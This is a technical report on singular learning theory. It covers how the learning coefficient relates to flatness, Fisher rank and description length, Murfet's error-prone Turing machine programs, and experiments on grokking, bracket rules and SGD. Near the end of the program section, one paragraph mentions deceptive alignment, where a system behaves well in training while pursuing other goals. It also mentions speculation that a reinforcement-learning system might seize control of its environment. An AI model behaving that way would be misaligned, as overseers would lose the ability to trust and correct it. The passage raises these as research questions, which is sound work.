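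Dinh and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than their title might suggest. They accept the empirical finding that, among the minima training reaches, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. They argue that flatness cannot explain this until someone fixes a parametrisation and justifies it. They suspect that the problem began with the original Bayesian argument, because reparametrisation changes flatness but not the KL divergence.

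The usual reply is to make sharpness scale-invariant by measuring the effect of relative changes in the weights. In the one-unit example, the nonzero eigenvalue in the coordinates log a and log b is 1 everywhere on the curve, so the 2.8 bits disappear. This amounts to specifying each weight to a fixed number of significant figures instead of decimal places.

Relative sharpness handles rescaling but not the arbitrary invertible changes of parameters that Dinh and colleagues also consider, which can make any minimum flatter or sharper than its neighbours. Weight normalisation, a common technique that stores each weight vector as a length and a direction, is a practical example. Relative sharpness is still a second-order measure, so it still has the zero eigenvalue and cannot distinguish a free direction from one in which the divergence grows like a fourth power. It also has no natural way to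 treat a weight of exactly zero, the value at which a network drops a unit.

### Counting only the directions that matter

Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, replace the parameter count with the rank of the Fisher matrix, which they call the local dimensionality. The rank, unlike an eigenvalue, doesn't change under a smooth invertible change of parameters. They expand the log-likelihood to second order around the best fit and integrate it against a Gaussian prior. In the version of March 2025, the complexity term for n observations amounts to

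½ Σ log(1 + nσhᵢ)

where h₁, h₂, … are the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian of the average loss and σ is the prior variance, here the same for all weights. When n is large this is (r/2) log n plus a bounded term, with r the rank.

For a million observations and σ = 1, a direction with eigenvalue 1 takes 10 bits, one with eigenvalue 0.001 takes 5, and one with eigenvalue 0.000001 takes half a bit. So the formula works without a sharp line between free directions and merely flat ones. Sun and Nielsen point out that most Fisher eigenvalues of deep networks are close to zero, and conclude that such networks are much simpler than their size suggests.

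For the ReLU unit with the true function ReLU(x), the rank is 1 and log n has the correct coefficient, ½. The bounded term still depends on where training stopped, and at large n it differs by the same 2.8 bits between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Sun and Nielsen concede that the Gaussian prior is not invariant under a change of parameters and that it counts equivalent networks more than once. They also use Jeffreys' prior, but it is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is degenerate, so they have to restrict it to a lower-dimensional set of parameters where the matrix is nondegenerate.

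The bound on the Fisher matrix's rank does not show that a network compresses the labels. For a classifier with m classes, the matrix computed on the n training inputs has rank at most n(m − 1), however many weights the classifier has. With 60,000 images and ten classes, that is 540,000 directions. At ½ log₂ n bits each, they come to 4.3 million bits, far below the 7.9 billion that BIC assigns to a network with a billion weights. But a sender with no model can transmit the 60,000 labels in 199,000 bits. Only a low actual rank, or very small eigenvalues, would show compression. A rank that grows in proportion to n also cannot serve as a fixed coefficient of log n.

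Small eigenvalues pose a further difficulty, because the number of directions that count depends partly on when training stopped. Sun and Nielsen assume that the trained network predicts every training label with a probability close to 1. A classifier's Fisher information goes to zero as its predictions approach certainty, so the eigenvalues shrink as training continues and the weights grow. Sun and Nielsen report no experiments and leave empirical work for later.

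### When half the rank is the right answer

The bounds already stated for the learning coefficient also hold near a single correct parameter:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ d/2

The lower bound holds because the divergence grows at least quadratically in r of the directions. If we fix the coordinates along the other d − r directions at values close to the correct parameter, the divergence curves upward in the remaining r coordinates throughout the neighbourhood. The points where it is at most ε therefore lie within a distance of order √ε of each other and fill a volume of at most a constant times ε^(r/2). Integrating over the fixed coordinates changes only the constant.

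The upper bound holds because the divergence rises at most quadratically around a correct parameter. The divergence therefore stays within ε throughout a ball whose radius is of order √ε and whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Both arguments assume that the divergence has continuous second derivatives, that the correct parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space, and that the prior density there is positive and finite.

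Half the rank is exact when the correct parameters fill all d − r remaining directions. Each setting of those d − r coordinates then has a correct parameter, and the parameters within a ball of radius √ε around it in the other r coordinates are nearly correct. This is the minimally singular case, and the curve ab = 1 is an example. Half the rank is too low when the divergence rises in some degenerate direction but more slowly than quadratically, as in N(w³,1) at w = 0.

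The rank also depends on which correct parameter one looks at, so one has to know where to measure it to get the model's learning coefficient. In the linear network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, let the true function be zero. The Fisher matrix has rank 9 if B = 0 and A is invertible, rank 7 at typical pairs in the 11-dimensional families, and rank 0 if both matrices are zero. The learning coefficient of the whole model is 3.5, which is half of 7. At a trained network of the first kind, half the rank is 4.5, which is the right exponent for a small region around those weights but too high for the model. Where both matrices are zero, half the rank is 0, but the true exponent is 3.5.

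### Two experiments from 2020

Murfet and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation. They generated data from small random networks with three inputs and three outputs, and trained networks of the same architecture on the data. They then froze the early layers and approximated the posterior over the last two layers, which have 18 weights, using both the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient of the posterior. For each method, they plotted the average excess loss on new data against 1/n and measured the slope. The theory predicts a slope of λ for exact Bayesian averaging over all the weights.

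With full-batch training, sampling over two layers did better than the single trained network in all four architectures. The relative gap between their slopes was smallest at 9.7 for sampling against 10.7 for the single network, and largest at 0.84 against 1.98. The Laplace approximation over two layers failed completely, and the paper lists its slope as infinite.

Singularity can't be the whole explanation. Murfet and colleagues also applied both methods to the last layer alone, where they expected the Laplace approximation to be sound. The Laplace slopes were between 1,100 and 2,200, while the sampling slopes were between 1.3 and 6.4. With the other layers frozen, the output is linear in the last layer's weights. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is then exactly Gaussian, so a Laplace approximation around its peak would be exact. Something else must have gone wrong,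 perhaps in the numerics, and the same problem may have affected the two-layer result. The slopes are also imperfect estimates of λ. A slope of 9.7 is above 9, the most that 18 weights could contribute, presumably because errors in the frozen layers add to it.

The other experiment tested whether λ rises with the complexity of the true function. The model was a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights, including biases. The true functions used three, four or five units, arranged symmetrically around the origin. Murfet and colleagues drew 1,000 observations per data set, sampled from the posterior at five temperatures and estimated λ from how fast the average loss rose with temperature. They repeated this with SiLU units, a smooth approximation to the ReLU, because the theory requires the divergence to be analytic and that of a ReLU network is not always so.

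| Units in the true function | Estimated λ, ReLU | Estimated λ, SiLU | Half the smallest Fisher rank, ReLU | Half the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 8 | 10.5 |

The estimates rise with the number of units for both activations, as predicted. But each increase is about 0.015, and most of the reported standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.03.

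A bigger problem is that the estimates are too low. Murfet and colleagues noticed that the estimate for five units is far below 8, the value for a minimally singular model, and inferred that the divergence does not behave like a quadratic near the true parameters. The rank of the Fisher matrix rules that out. Each working unit has four weights, but they can be rescaled without changing the function, which leaves three directions that do change it. The output bias adds one more. With five working units, the matrix therefore has rank 16, and the correct parameters fill the other five dimensions. The divergence is quadratic in the 16 directions that change the function, so λ is 8, and an estimate of 0.56 cannot be the coefficient that governs large samples.

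The experiment may have measured something coarser, because at the temperatures used, 1,000 observations count for about as much as 100 would in an ordinary posterior, and the prior gave each network weight a standard deviation of 50. The sampler may also have failed to explore the posterior. A straight line fits the losses closely, with R² above 0.97 in every row, but a fit over five neighbouring temperatures gives little information about how the volume shrinks at much finer tolerances, so it does not distinguish between these explanations.

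## Programs read with errors: when simple does not mean short

Nobody can read off the length of the program that a trained network has learned, whereas one can measure an ordinary computer program by counting its symbols. In 2024 Daniel Murfet used programs to argue that a Bayesian's preference for simple solutions is more than a preference for short ones.

His example is a universal Turing machine that sometimes misreads its program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules while reading and writing symbols on a tape. A universal one takes any other machine's table as its program and carries it out. Murfet and Troiani (2025) developed the example into a general theory in *Programs as Singularities*. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

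### A program as the corner of a cube

A program of N binary symbols is one of 2ᴺ separate strings with nothing between them, so there is no volume of near-optimal programs to measure. Murfet makes the space of programs continuous by giving each symbol a probability of being misread. For example, if the first symbol is 0, the machine reads it as 1 with probability w₁ each time. The symbol is an ordinary 0 when w₁ = 0 and an ordinary 1 when w₁ = 1. With one such probability per symbol, the possible programs fill an N-dimensional cube whose corners are the error-free programs.

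Because the machine draws a fresh sample at every reading and runs for a fixed number of steps, the probability of each output y for a given input x is a polynomial in the misreading probabilities. The cube therefore parametrizes a statistical model p(y|x,w). With a prior density on the cube and data from some true program, the model has a near-optimal volume and a learning coefficient λ, like the Gaussian models and the networks.

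Two programs that always give the same correct answers fit every data set equally well. A Bayesian compares them by the posterior probability of a small neighbourhood around each program's corner. As data accumulate, the posterior increasingly favours the neighbourhood with the lower local learning coefficient. If the coefficients differ by 1/4, the odds in its favour grow roughly like n^(1/4), which is about 32 at a million observations.

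A symbol that never affects the output adds nothing to λ, so programs that use fewer symbols have an advantage, as the usual intuition predicts. The intuition also predicts that each symbol in use adds 1/2 to λ.

### The lemma step by step

Suppose every symbol of the program is held at its exact value except one, which the machine misreads with probability ε. If the output is still correct on every input after any s misreadings of that symbol, then by Murfet's lemma the symbol contributes at most 1/(s+2) to λ.

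1. If the machine reads the symbol l times, a particular pattern of readings with b errors has probability ε^b (1−ε)^(l−b).
2. The probability e(ε) of a wrong output is the sum of these terms over the patterns that spoil the output. All such patterns contain at least s+1 errors, so e(ε) has no power of ε below s+1.
3. As a substitute for the KL divergence, Murfet uses a polynomial H. For each input, it adds up the squared differences between the true and the modelled output probabilities, and it then averages over inputs.
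4. The coefficient of εᵗ in H is a sum of products. Each product multiplies a derivative of order j of an output probability by one of order t−j, where j runs from 1 to t−1. All derivatives up to order s vanish. When t is at most s+1, both factors have order s or less, so the coefficient is zero.
5. The first power that can survive is therefore ε^(s+2). A divergence that grows like ε^k in one parameter has λ = 1/k, and a higher power gives a smaller λ, so λ is at most 1/(s+2).

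The fourth step is looser than necessary, because a product vanishes when either factor does. For every t up to 2s+1, either j or t−j is at most s, so the first power that can have a nonzero coefficient is ε^(2s+2), and the bound tightens to 1/(2s+2). This also follows without derivatives, because H is a sum of squares of quantities that start at ε^(s+1).

Murfet and Troiani prove a more general version. They choose d of the possible errors and fix everything else in the program at its exact value. If the machine corrects every combination of up to C of the chosen errors, then λ for this restricted model is at most d/(2(C+1)). Setting d = 1 and C = s gives the tighter bound.

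### When squared differences can replace the KL divergence

Replacing the KL divergence with H is valid only if the two stay within a constant factor of each other near the correct program. This fails when the true program's answers are certain, because the divergence is then −log(1−e), or about e for small e, while H is proportional to e². For an unprotected symbol, the divergence grows linearly in ε and λ is 1, twice the value calculated from H. The usual upper bound of 1/2 per parameter doesn't apply because the correct program is on the boundary of the parameter space, where the divergence can rise linearly.

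Murfet assumed the equivalence in 2024. To prove it, Murfet and Troiani mix a small amount μ of random guessing into both the truth and the model, so that no answer has probability zero. They then show that the divergence and H are comparable near a correct program, and therefore have the same λ.

| Misreadings survived (s) | Murfet's bound on λ | Bound from the squares | Bound when answers are certain |
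|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The amount of guessing, μ, also determines how much data is needed for the squared rule to apply. When μ is small, the divergence is about e²/μ for e well below μ and roughly e for e much larger than μ. At a tolerance of 1/n, the squared rule therefore applies only when n is well above 1/μ. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be too small for any experiment to detect. But if guessing is undetectable in n observations, n is below 1/μ, and the description length still follows the last column of the table. Protection against misreading lowers λ in both regimes, but the coefficients differ by a factor of two.

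### One bit and a majority vote

Suppose the program's answer is a single stored bit, and the observed answer is flipped one time in ten regardless of what the program does. This is enough noise for the squared rule to apply at a million observations, so the divergence is about 3.6e², where e is again the probability that the program itself gives a wrong answer.

A program that reads the bit once has e = ε and λ = 1/2. Now let the machine read the same bit three times and take a majority vote, with no errors in the voting itself. The vote fails when two or three readings are wrong, so

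e = 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

The divergence grows like ε⁴, and λ is 1/4. This matches the tighter bound for s = 1, whereas the original bound gives 1/3.

Suppose instead that the program stores three copies of the bit, each with its own misreading probability, and reads each copy once. The vote now fails with probability

e = ε₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₃ + ε₂ε₃ − 2ε₁ε₂ε₃

Near the corner, scaling all three probabilities by a factor c scales e by c², so the region where e is at most t has volume about (2π/3)·t^(3/2). A tolerance of ε on the divergence allows t of order √ε. The volume therefore shrinks like ε^(3/4), and λ is 3/4, compared with the 3/2 that a parameter count gives.

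| Program | λ | Bits at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, read once | 1/2 | 10.9 |
| One bit, read three times, with a vote | 1/4 | 6.2 |
| Three copies of the bit, with a vote | 3/4 | 15.3 |
| Three different bits, all needed | 3/2 | 35.2 |

Three redundant bits take less than half as many bits to describe as three bits that all matter, although both programs have three parameters. Part of the reason is that the correct parameters for the redundant bits fill three edges of the cube instead of one isolated corner. If the machine never misreads two of the copies, the third copy's parameter can take any value. The edges meet at the error-free program, which has a lower λ than any other point on them, much as the centre of the tanh unit's cross is its most degenerate point.

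The shorter program is still preferred. At a million observations, the near-optimal volume for the single unprotected bit is about 21 times that for the three copies. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the same calculation gives λ = k/(k+1) for k copies (k odd), which rises towards 1. For 101 copies, λ is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for a single bit. Parameter count would give 50.5 for the 101 copies, which is about 50 times too large, but it still correctly ranks the single bit ahead of them.

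Reading the bit three times beats reading it once by about 25 to 1, but the program stores no more data, and the comparison leaves out the instructions for repeating and voting. Suppose a program has N symbols that all matter, and each run reads each symbol once. Running it three times and voting halves its coefficient λ from N/2 to N/4. If the instructions for this need v more symbols, which the voting does not protect, the total is N/4 + v/2, which is lower than N/2 when N is more than 2v. With 100 symbols and 20 more for voting, λ falls from 50 to 35, so the longer program is favored.

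This calculation assumes that v stays small, which may be impossible on a real Turing machine because the machine has to preserve the input, keep track of which run it is on and remember earlier answers. Murfet and Troiani do not settle whether error correction can give a net benefit this way, but they note that voting may help if the voting mechanism is itself protected from errors. In their set-up, the answer is the machine's state after a fixed number of steps. One misreading of the entry that sets the final state can therefore change the answer, so no program can correct all single errors.

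### A small machine with 30 possible errors

Murfet and Troiani work through a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. Its table has six rules, one for each combination of symbol (A, B or blank) and state (accept or reject). Each rule specifies a symbol to write, a new state and a move. There are 30 error probabilities, one for each way to misread an entry. They run the machine for two steps on the six strings of length one or two.

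One entry makes the machine switch to "accept" when it reads an A in the state "reject". The universal machine samples this entry eight times during a run. Misreading any one of seven of these samples changes none of the six answers, but misreading the remaining one makes the machine reject BA. This sensitivity to one sample is enough to make H quadratic, so λ along this direction is 1/2, the same as for an entirely unprotected symbol.

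Of the 30 possible errors, 24 cannot spoil any answer on their own, though two of them together can. With the other six fixed at zero, λ is at most 24/4 = 6, whereas a parameter count gives 12.

The remaining six errors show a difference between this model and an ordinary network. The matrix of second derivatives of H has rank 4, because two combinations of these errors cancel. But they cancel only if some misreading probabilities are negative. Within the actual parameter space, each of the six errors can only increase the probability of a wrong answer, so each contributes 1/2 to λ. For the full machine with a uniform prior, this puts λ between 3 and 9. Half the rank would give 2, and half the number of parameters would give 15.

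Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian posterior can distinguish between two programs that compute the same function, because it depends on how they compute it. They call this view structural Bayesianism. It goes further than the classical formula, in which only the number of parameters matters to leading order. Their example supports this view for one small machine, but it doesn't establish that the program the posterior favours is the one a human would find simpler or better organised.

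### The choice of universal machine

Program length also depends on the universal machine that reads the program, but switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, since one machine can simulate the other. There is no such theorem for λ. Murfet and Troiani write that different universal machines lead to different geometries, and that they know of no theory of which features would stay the same.

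They describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of executing that part. Errors in the skipped instructions then have no effect, so λ does not depend on the structure of those instructions. A less extreme machine could read every symbol three times and use the majority. A single bit would then have λ = 1/4 without any error correction in the program. The difference between 1/4 and 1/2 multiplies log n, so its effect grows with the amount of data, unlike that of the constant in the theorem about program length.

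The comparison with networks also depends on how errors occur. In Murfet's model, each reading draws an independent sample, so rereading the same bit helps. A network's learning coefficient instead describes what happens when a weight shifts, and a shifted weight has the same value every time the network uses it. A vote over three uses of that weight therefore cannot correct the error. Separately stored copies are the closer analogue of redundancy in a network, and in the bit example they raise λ above that of a single copy.

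### Short programs and the learning coefficient

There is a more direct link between program length and λ that does not involve misreading. Ray Solomonoff defined the probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine, fed with random bits as its program, begins its output with that string. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs are likely. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that this distribution M satisfies

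−log M(data) ≤ F + a constant

where F is the free energy of any model that meets the conditions below. In a singular model F contains the term λ log n, so this bound on Solomonoff's code length does too.

The proof constructs one program that imitates a Bayesian with a given model. The program divides the parameter space into small cubes and picks one at random, in proportion to its prior probability. It generates each observation from the distribution at the current cube's centre, picking a smaller cube inside the current one when it needs more precision. The cubes shrink fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the t-th observation is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however many observations there are. The program therefore assigns the data nearly the same probability as the Bayesian average, and M assigns them at least a constant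 times the program's probability.

That constant covers the description of the architecture and the prior, while λ log n covers the choice of parameters within them. The theorem requires a bounded parameter space, observations of fixed length in bits, computable probabilities that change smoothly enough with the parameters, and a positive lower bound on every probability. The λ log n term also requires the conditions of Watanabe's free-energy theorem.

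The theorem gives only an upper bound, which can be far from tight. For a coin model with a smooth positive prior, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 whether the probability of heads is exactly 0.5 or a number with endless patternless digits. But a short program can specify 0.5 exactly, so the shortest description of fair tosses needs no term that grows with log n. Likewise, if a short program generates all the weights of a network, Solomonoff's code could be shorter as a result, but λ would not reflect this.

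### The dispute over networks

Murfet originally claimed that the familiar account, which equates Bayesian simplicity with short description length, is incomplete. He also wrote that the two are related only in regular models, which exclude neural networks. One reader found these statements hard to reconcile, because the first leaves description length as part of the explanation, while the second rules out the relation for networks entirely. The reader would have said that Bayesian statistics favours short descriptions for typical models, with important caveats for networks.

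Murfet replied that regular models are not typical in discussions of machine learning, which are usually about neural networks. He conceded that his own example may be atypical, since it is neither a network nor a standard statistical model, and that it is unclear how far the observation generalises. He thinks it illustrates a general mistake, which is to assume that intuitions from regular models hold "with some caveats" for networks. He said this often leads people badly astray. He did not claim to know what networks favour, but guessed that it is more complex than "something like description length".

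The reader's objection about the two claims is sound, and it arises because one term refers to several quantities. The relation holds by definition for free energy. For the parameter count, the proof covers only regular models, so "confined to regular models" is close to the truth. "Incomplete" suits program length, because the misreading example shows that two equally long programs can have different coefficients.

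The evidence from networks supports Murfet on the size of the caveats. A caveat would be enough if the parameter count were off by a constant, or by a fixed factor that preserved its rankings. But the parameter count got the ranking wrong in the linear network with a hidden layer. His Turing machine is weaker evidence than the linear network because its errors work differently from shifts in a network's weights. Such an atypical example can refute a universal rule, but it can't show how often the rule fails in practice.

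Murfet also warned in 2024 against presuming a fundamental connection between Bayesian simplicity in networks and any simple notion of description length until someone proved a general result. The singular two-part code of 2025, which he co-authored, provides much of that result, since its redundancy grows as λ log n under the conditions of its theorem. But its notion of description length is still not simple, because its codeword lengths reflect volumes in parameter space, which nobody can find by counting weights or lines of code.

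The errors in Murfet's model occur in the program, and Murfet and Troiani state that the inputs are never uncertain. The lemma describes a Bayesian posterior, and Murfet wrote that its relation to the training of neural networks is not understood. The bit example therefore does not support a later reader's conclusion that training selects programs that are robust to errors in their inputs. Murfet said it was unknown whether training favours error correction, and suggested "backup heads", parts of a language model that take over when another part is disabled, as a possible case. These resemble separately stored copies more than repeated readings, so the bit example alone gives no reason to expect a lower λ from them.

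Murfet raised these questions partly because of AI alignment. He hoped that a better understanding of what learning favours could help estimate how likely deceptive alignment is, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. He also speculated that a system trained by reinforcement learning might take control of its environment to correct its own errors, which would let it use a simpler policy. The lemma does not answer either question. To argue that deceptive systems are likely because their goals are short to write down, one would need to show that short goals also have a low learning coefficient in the network concerned, and that training favours a low coefficient.

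## Small networks with two solutions that fit equally well

A network can often fit its training data in more than one way. It may memorize the answers or learn the rule behind them, and sometimes two different rules fit every training example. Such solutions have the same parameter count because they are different settings of the same weights, but the learning coefficient can distinguish them if it is measured separately around each one. Calculations without a named source are the author's own.

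### Loss against λ within one network

Let U be a small region around trained weights w*. Restricting the free-energy integral to U gives the region's local free energy:

F(U) ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

Here λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), measured only near w*. The approximation drops the multiplicity correction and a bounded term. The posterior probability of a region U is proportional to exp(−F(U)). In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) therefore write the log odds between two regions as n times the difference in loss plus log n times the difference in λ.

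The loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only as log n, so with enough data the more accurate solution always has the lower total. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 nats per observation higher than solution B's, but its λ is 50 lower. With 50,000 observations, A's loss term is 50 nats higher and its λ term is 541 nats lower, so its total is 491 nats lower. The totals are equal at about 670,000 observations, and at a million B's total is 309 nats lower. BIC gives both solutions the same penalty, so it ranks B first at every sample size.

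The switch is abrupt, since 1 per cent more data at the crossover takes the odds from even to about 500 to 1 in favour of B. The position of the crossover is less certain. If B is the true distribution, the total difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 37 nats, enough to move the crossover by 40,000 observations. The dropped terms can move it further.

Chen, Lau and colleagues studied such switches in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using a small network whose solutions include regular polygons in a two-dimensional hidden layer. As the sample grows, the posterior moves from solutions with high loss and low λ to solutions with low loss and high λ. Gradient descent moved in the same direction during training.

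### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) treats this as a move between two regions of near-zero training loss, from a memorising region with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. The number of observations stays fixed throughout, so the crossover in the example above cannot explain the timing. The paper leaves the timing to the dynamics of training and uses λ only to identify which region a Bayesian would prefer.

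In their main experiment, they trained a network on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. The network has 162,816 weights and one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. They trained it from 100 random seeds. During training, they estimated λ using only the training data, by measuring how much the loss rises when a sampler perturbs the weights.

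Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed sharply. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of curvature, rose and fell with λ during the transition, but afterwards it rose again while λ kept falling until it levelled off. A curvature-based measure of flatness would therefore have indicated that the network was becoming more complex after it had generalised.

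These curves support the idea that the generalising region has the lower coefficient. When Cullen and colleagues changed the sampler's settings on one trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and interpreted only the relative values.

Their formulas do not support the ranking. For a typical generalising solution, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units and p the modulus. Here λ is 80,896, only 512 less than half the number of weights. For a memorising solution with frozen input weights, they derive a λ between 2,783 and 27,136. At face value, the memorising solution is simpler by a factor of about three or more.

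The comparison is uneven because frozen weights cannot contribute to λ. The larger formula also fails at this width because it needs 161,792 independent directions that change the function, but a function with 2,809 inputs and 53 outputs has only 148,877 values to change. Cullen and colleagues call the formula a generic reference value that a more structured solution could fall below. The case for a lower λ after grokking therefore rests on the measured curves.

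Another of their measurements complicates the idea that λ reflects the simplicity of the learned rule. Across networks of different widths that all learned modular addition, the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, so it rose with the parameter count even though the task stayed the same. In the linear network with a hidden layer, by contrast, λ stopped growing once the layer was wide enough.

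### Choosing between two bracket rules

Wang and Murfet tried to change λ, not just track it. Their task, taken from Li and colleagues, is to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The 200,000 training strings exclude any that contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. The data therefore fit two rules perfectly, "Nested", which checks the order, and "Equal-Count", which only compares the totals. Testing a trained network on the excluded strings shows which rule it follows, because Equal-Count wrongly accepts all of them, while Nested rejects them.

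The method has four steps.

1. Take 30 trained networks, some close to Nested and some close to Equal-Count.
2. For each of 1,024 training strings, estimate how λ at each network would respond if that string had more weight in the data. Wang and Murfet call this response a susceptibility.
3. Find the strings for which the response differs most between the three networks closest to Nested and the three closest to Equal-Count.
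4. Generate more strings of the same kind, substitute them for some of the original incorrect strings, and train 100 new networks on each modified dataset.

Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and adding them to the data should raise λ for Nested. "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by two, and the running count of closing brackets is ahead for at least as much of the string as the running count of opening brackets. Adding these should raise λ for Equal-Count. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the two rules remain equally accurate on the new data.

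| Training data | Estimated change in λ | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | higher for Nested, negligible for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | lower for both, most of all for Nested | 0.497 |

When the data included more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" strings, Nested became more common, although λ did not change as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation to hold. Still, in both cases the rule whose λ fell relative to the other's became more common.

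The results went in the predicted direction both times, which is encouraging, but another explanation is possible. An "almost nested" string has correct order until its last two symbols, and a network can reject it by comparing totals. Adding thousands of copies of such strings may directly teach the network to count, whatever happens to λ. Comparing these results with those for strings chosen by a simpler measure, such as the loss early in training, would help separate the two explanations.

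The results on the original dataset are also hard to predict from λ. With 200,000 observations and equal loss, a difference of 1 in λ corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1, so a Bayesian posterior would normally put nearly all its weight on one rule. Yet some networks trained on this dataset learned one rule and some learned the other. Either the two values of λ are within a few tenths of each other, or bounded terms happen to offset the difference, or training does not sample from the posterior. Li and colleagues had already found that the proportions depend on the random initial weights, which supports the last explanation.

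Neither the grokking study nor the bracket study encodes any data or compresses any weights, so neither compares λ with an explicit description length. The bracket task allows an informal comparison with program length. Equal-Count is plausibly the shorter rule, since Nested has to check the order as well as the totals, and most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count. But the length of each rule is the same for all three datasets, so it cannot explain why the proportion of networks learning each rule changed, whereas λ could explain the change because it depends on the data.

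Wang and Murfet also applied susceptibilities to a language model with three million parameters. They identified tokens that continue a phrase repeated from earlier in the text and gave them zero weight in training. This almost entirely prevented the model from forming induction heads, the attention heads that copy such continuations. Giving those tokens more weight made the heads form earlier. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify the data that gives rise to a known mechanism, but it does not test λ as a way of choosing between equally accurate solutions.

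### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian who averages over all weight vectors. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead follows one path from random initial weights, taking small steps to reduce the loss on random batches of data. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, and they describe this assumption as a hypothesis with some support. Cullen and colleagues also leave open how SGD relates to the posterior.

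Langevin dynamics is the closest link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. It adds random noise of equal strength in every direction to each gradient step and, with small steps and enough time, samples weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of batches, and its strength depends on the weights. At a solution that fits every training example exactly, the gradient of the squared error is zero for each example, so the noise disappears and, without weight decay, the weights stop changing.

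Even a tiny amount of noise can matter if training lasts long enough. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that taking time to infinity and noise to zero can give different results depending on which limit is taken first. Training without noise can stay stuck at a solution that a noisy process would eventually leave.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with λ as the local dimension of the pores. In a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady state proportional to exp(−γL/D), where L is the loss, γ the learning rate and D the speed of diffusion. This is a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to a power as in WBIC. They set

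D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s)

where ξ is a length scale and s, the spectral dimension, describes how fast SGD spreads through the region. The power therefore depends on λ, and SGD concentrates on some regions more than a Bayesian would because it cannot easily reach the others.

They tested this by training many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. They sampled the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which computes its gradients on batches, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD mostly found solutions with low λ, but it favoured a different cluster from the one the posterior favoured. After they corrected for tempering, the KL divergence between the SGD and posterior distributions over clusters was only 0.009.

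That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ = 0.5 after checking how well different values fitted. For any ξ below 1, their formula also makes diffusion faster where λ is higher, but their discussion describes the reverse. The steady state they derive is local, so it does not by itself give the relative odds of two distant solutions. The theory also assumes that a steady state exists, and it does not explicitly cover Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

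They also report that the model fits how weights drift late in training, in language models with 1 to 33 million parameters and in image classifiers. These fits provide little evidence about λ, because the researchers calculate s by multiplying the drift's measured growth exponent by 2λ. Their predicted inequality s ≤ λ therefore holds whenever the weights drift no faster than in ordinary diffusion, whatever the value of λ. They also found a strong correlation between average λ and total drift in networks trained on handwritten digits, which is more relevant.

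The SGLD reference is itself uncertain. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that such samplers are not theoretically guaranteed to cover a network's whole posterior, although its benchmark shows that they recover useful information near a given solution. This supports using them to estimate the local coefficient, but gives less support for using them to compare how much probability lies in separate clusters.

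*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training draws samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to explore the posterior. So would SGD, and its distribution also differs from the posterior at small scales.

In other explanations of grokking, the timing depends on barriers in the loss. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network stays trapped in a low-accuracy state until SGD noise carries it over a barrier. That account is compatible with a lower λ on the other side, but λ alone does not give the barrier's height or the time needed to cross it.

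The learning rate gives more direct evidence that the optimiser matters. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 127 with 20 per cent of the pairs. With Adam, the networks generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. The data and architecture were the same, and the ordinary posterior has no learning rate. Treating a higher learning rate as a higher temperature would weaken the preference for a lower λ at equal loss, but would not reverse it. In Cullen and colleagues' networks, by contrast, higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak in λ.

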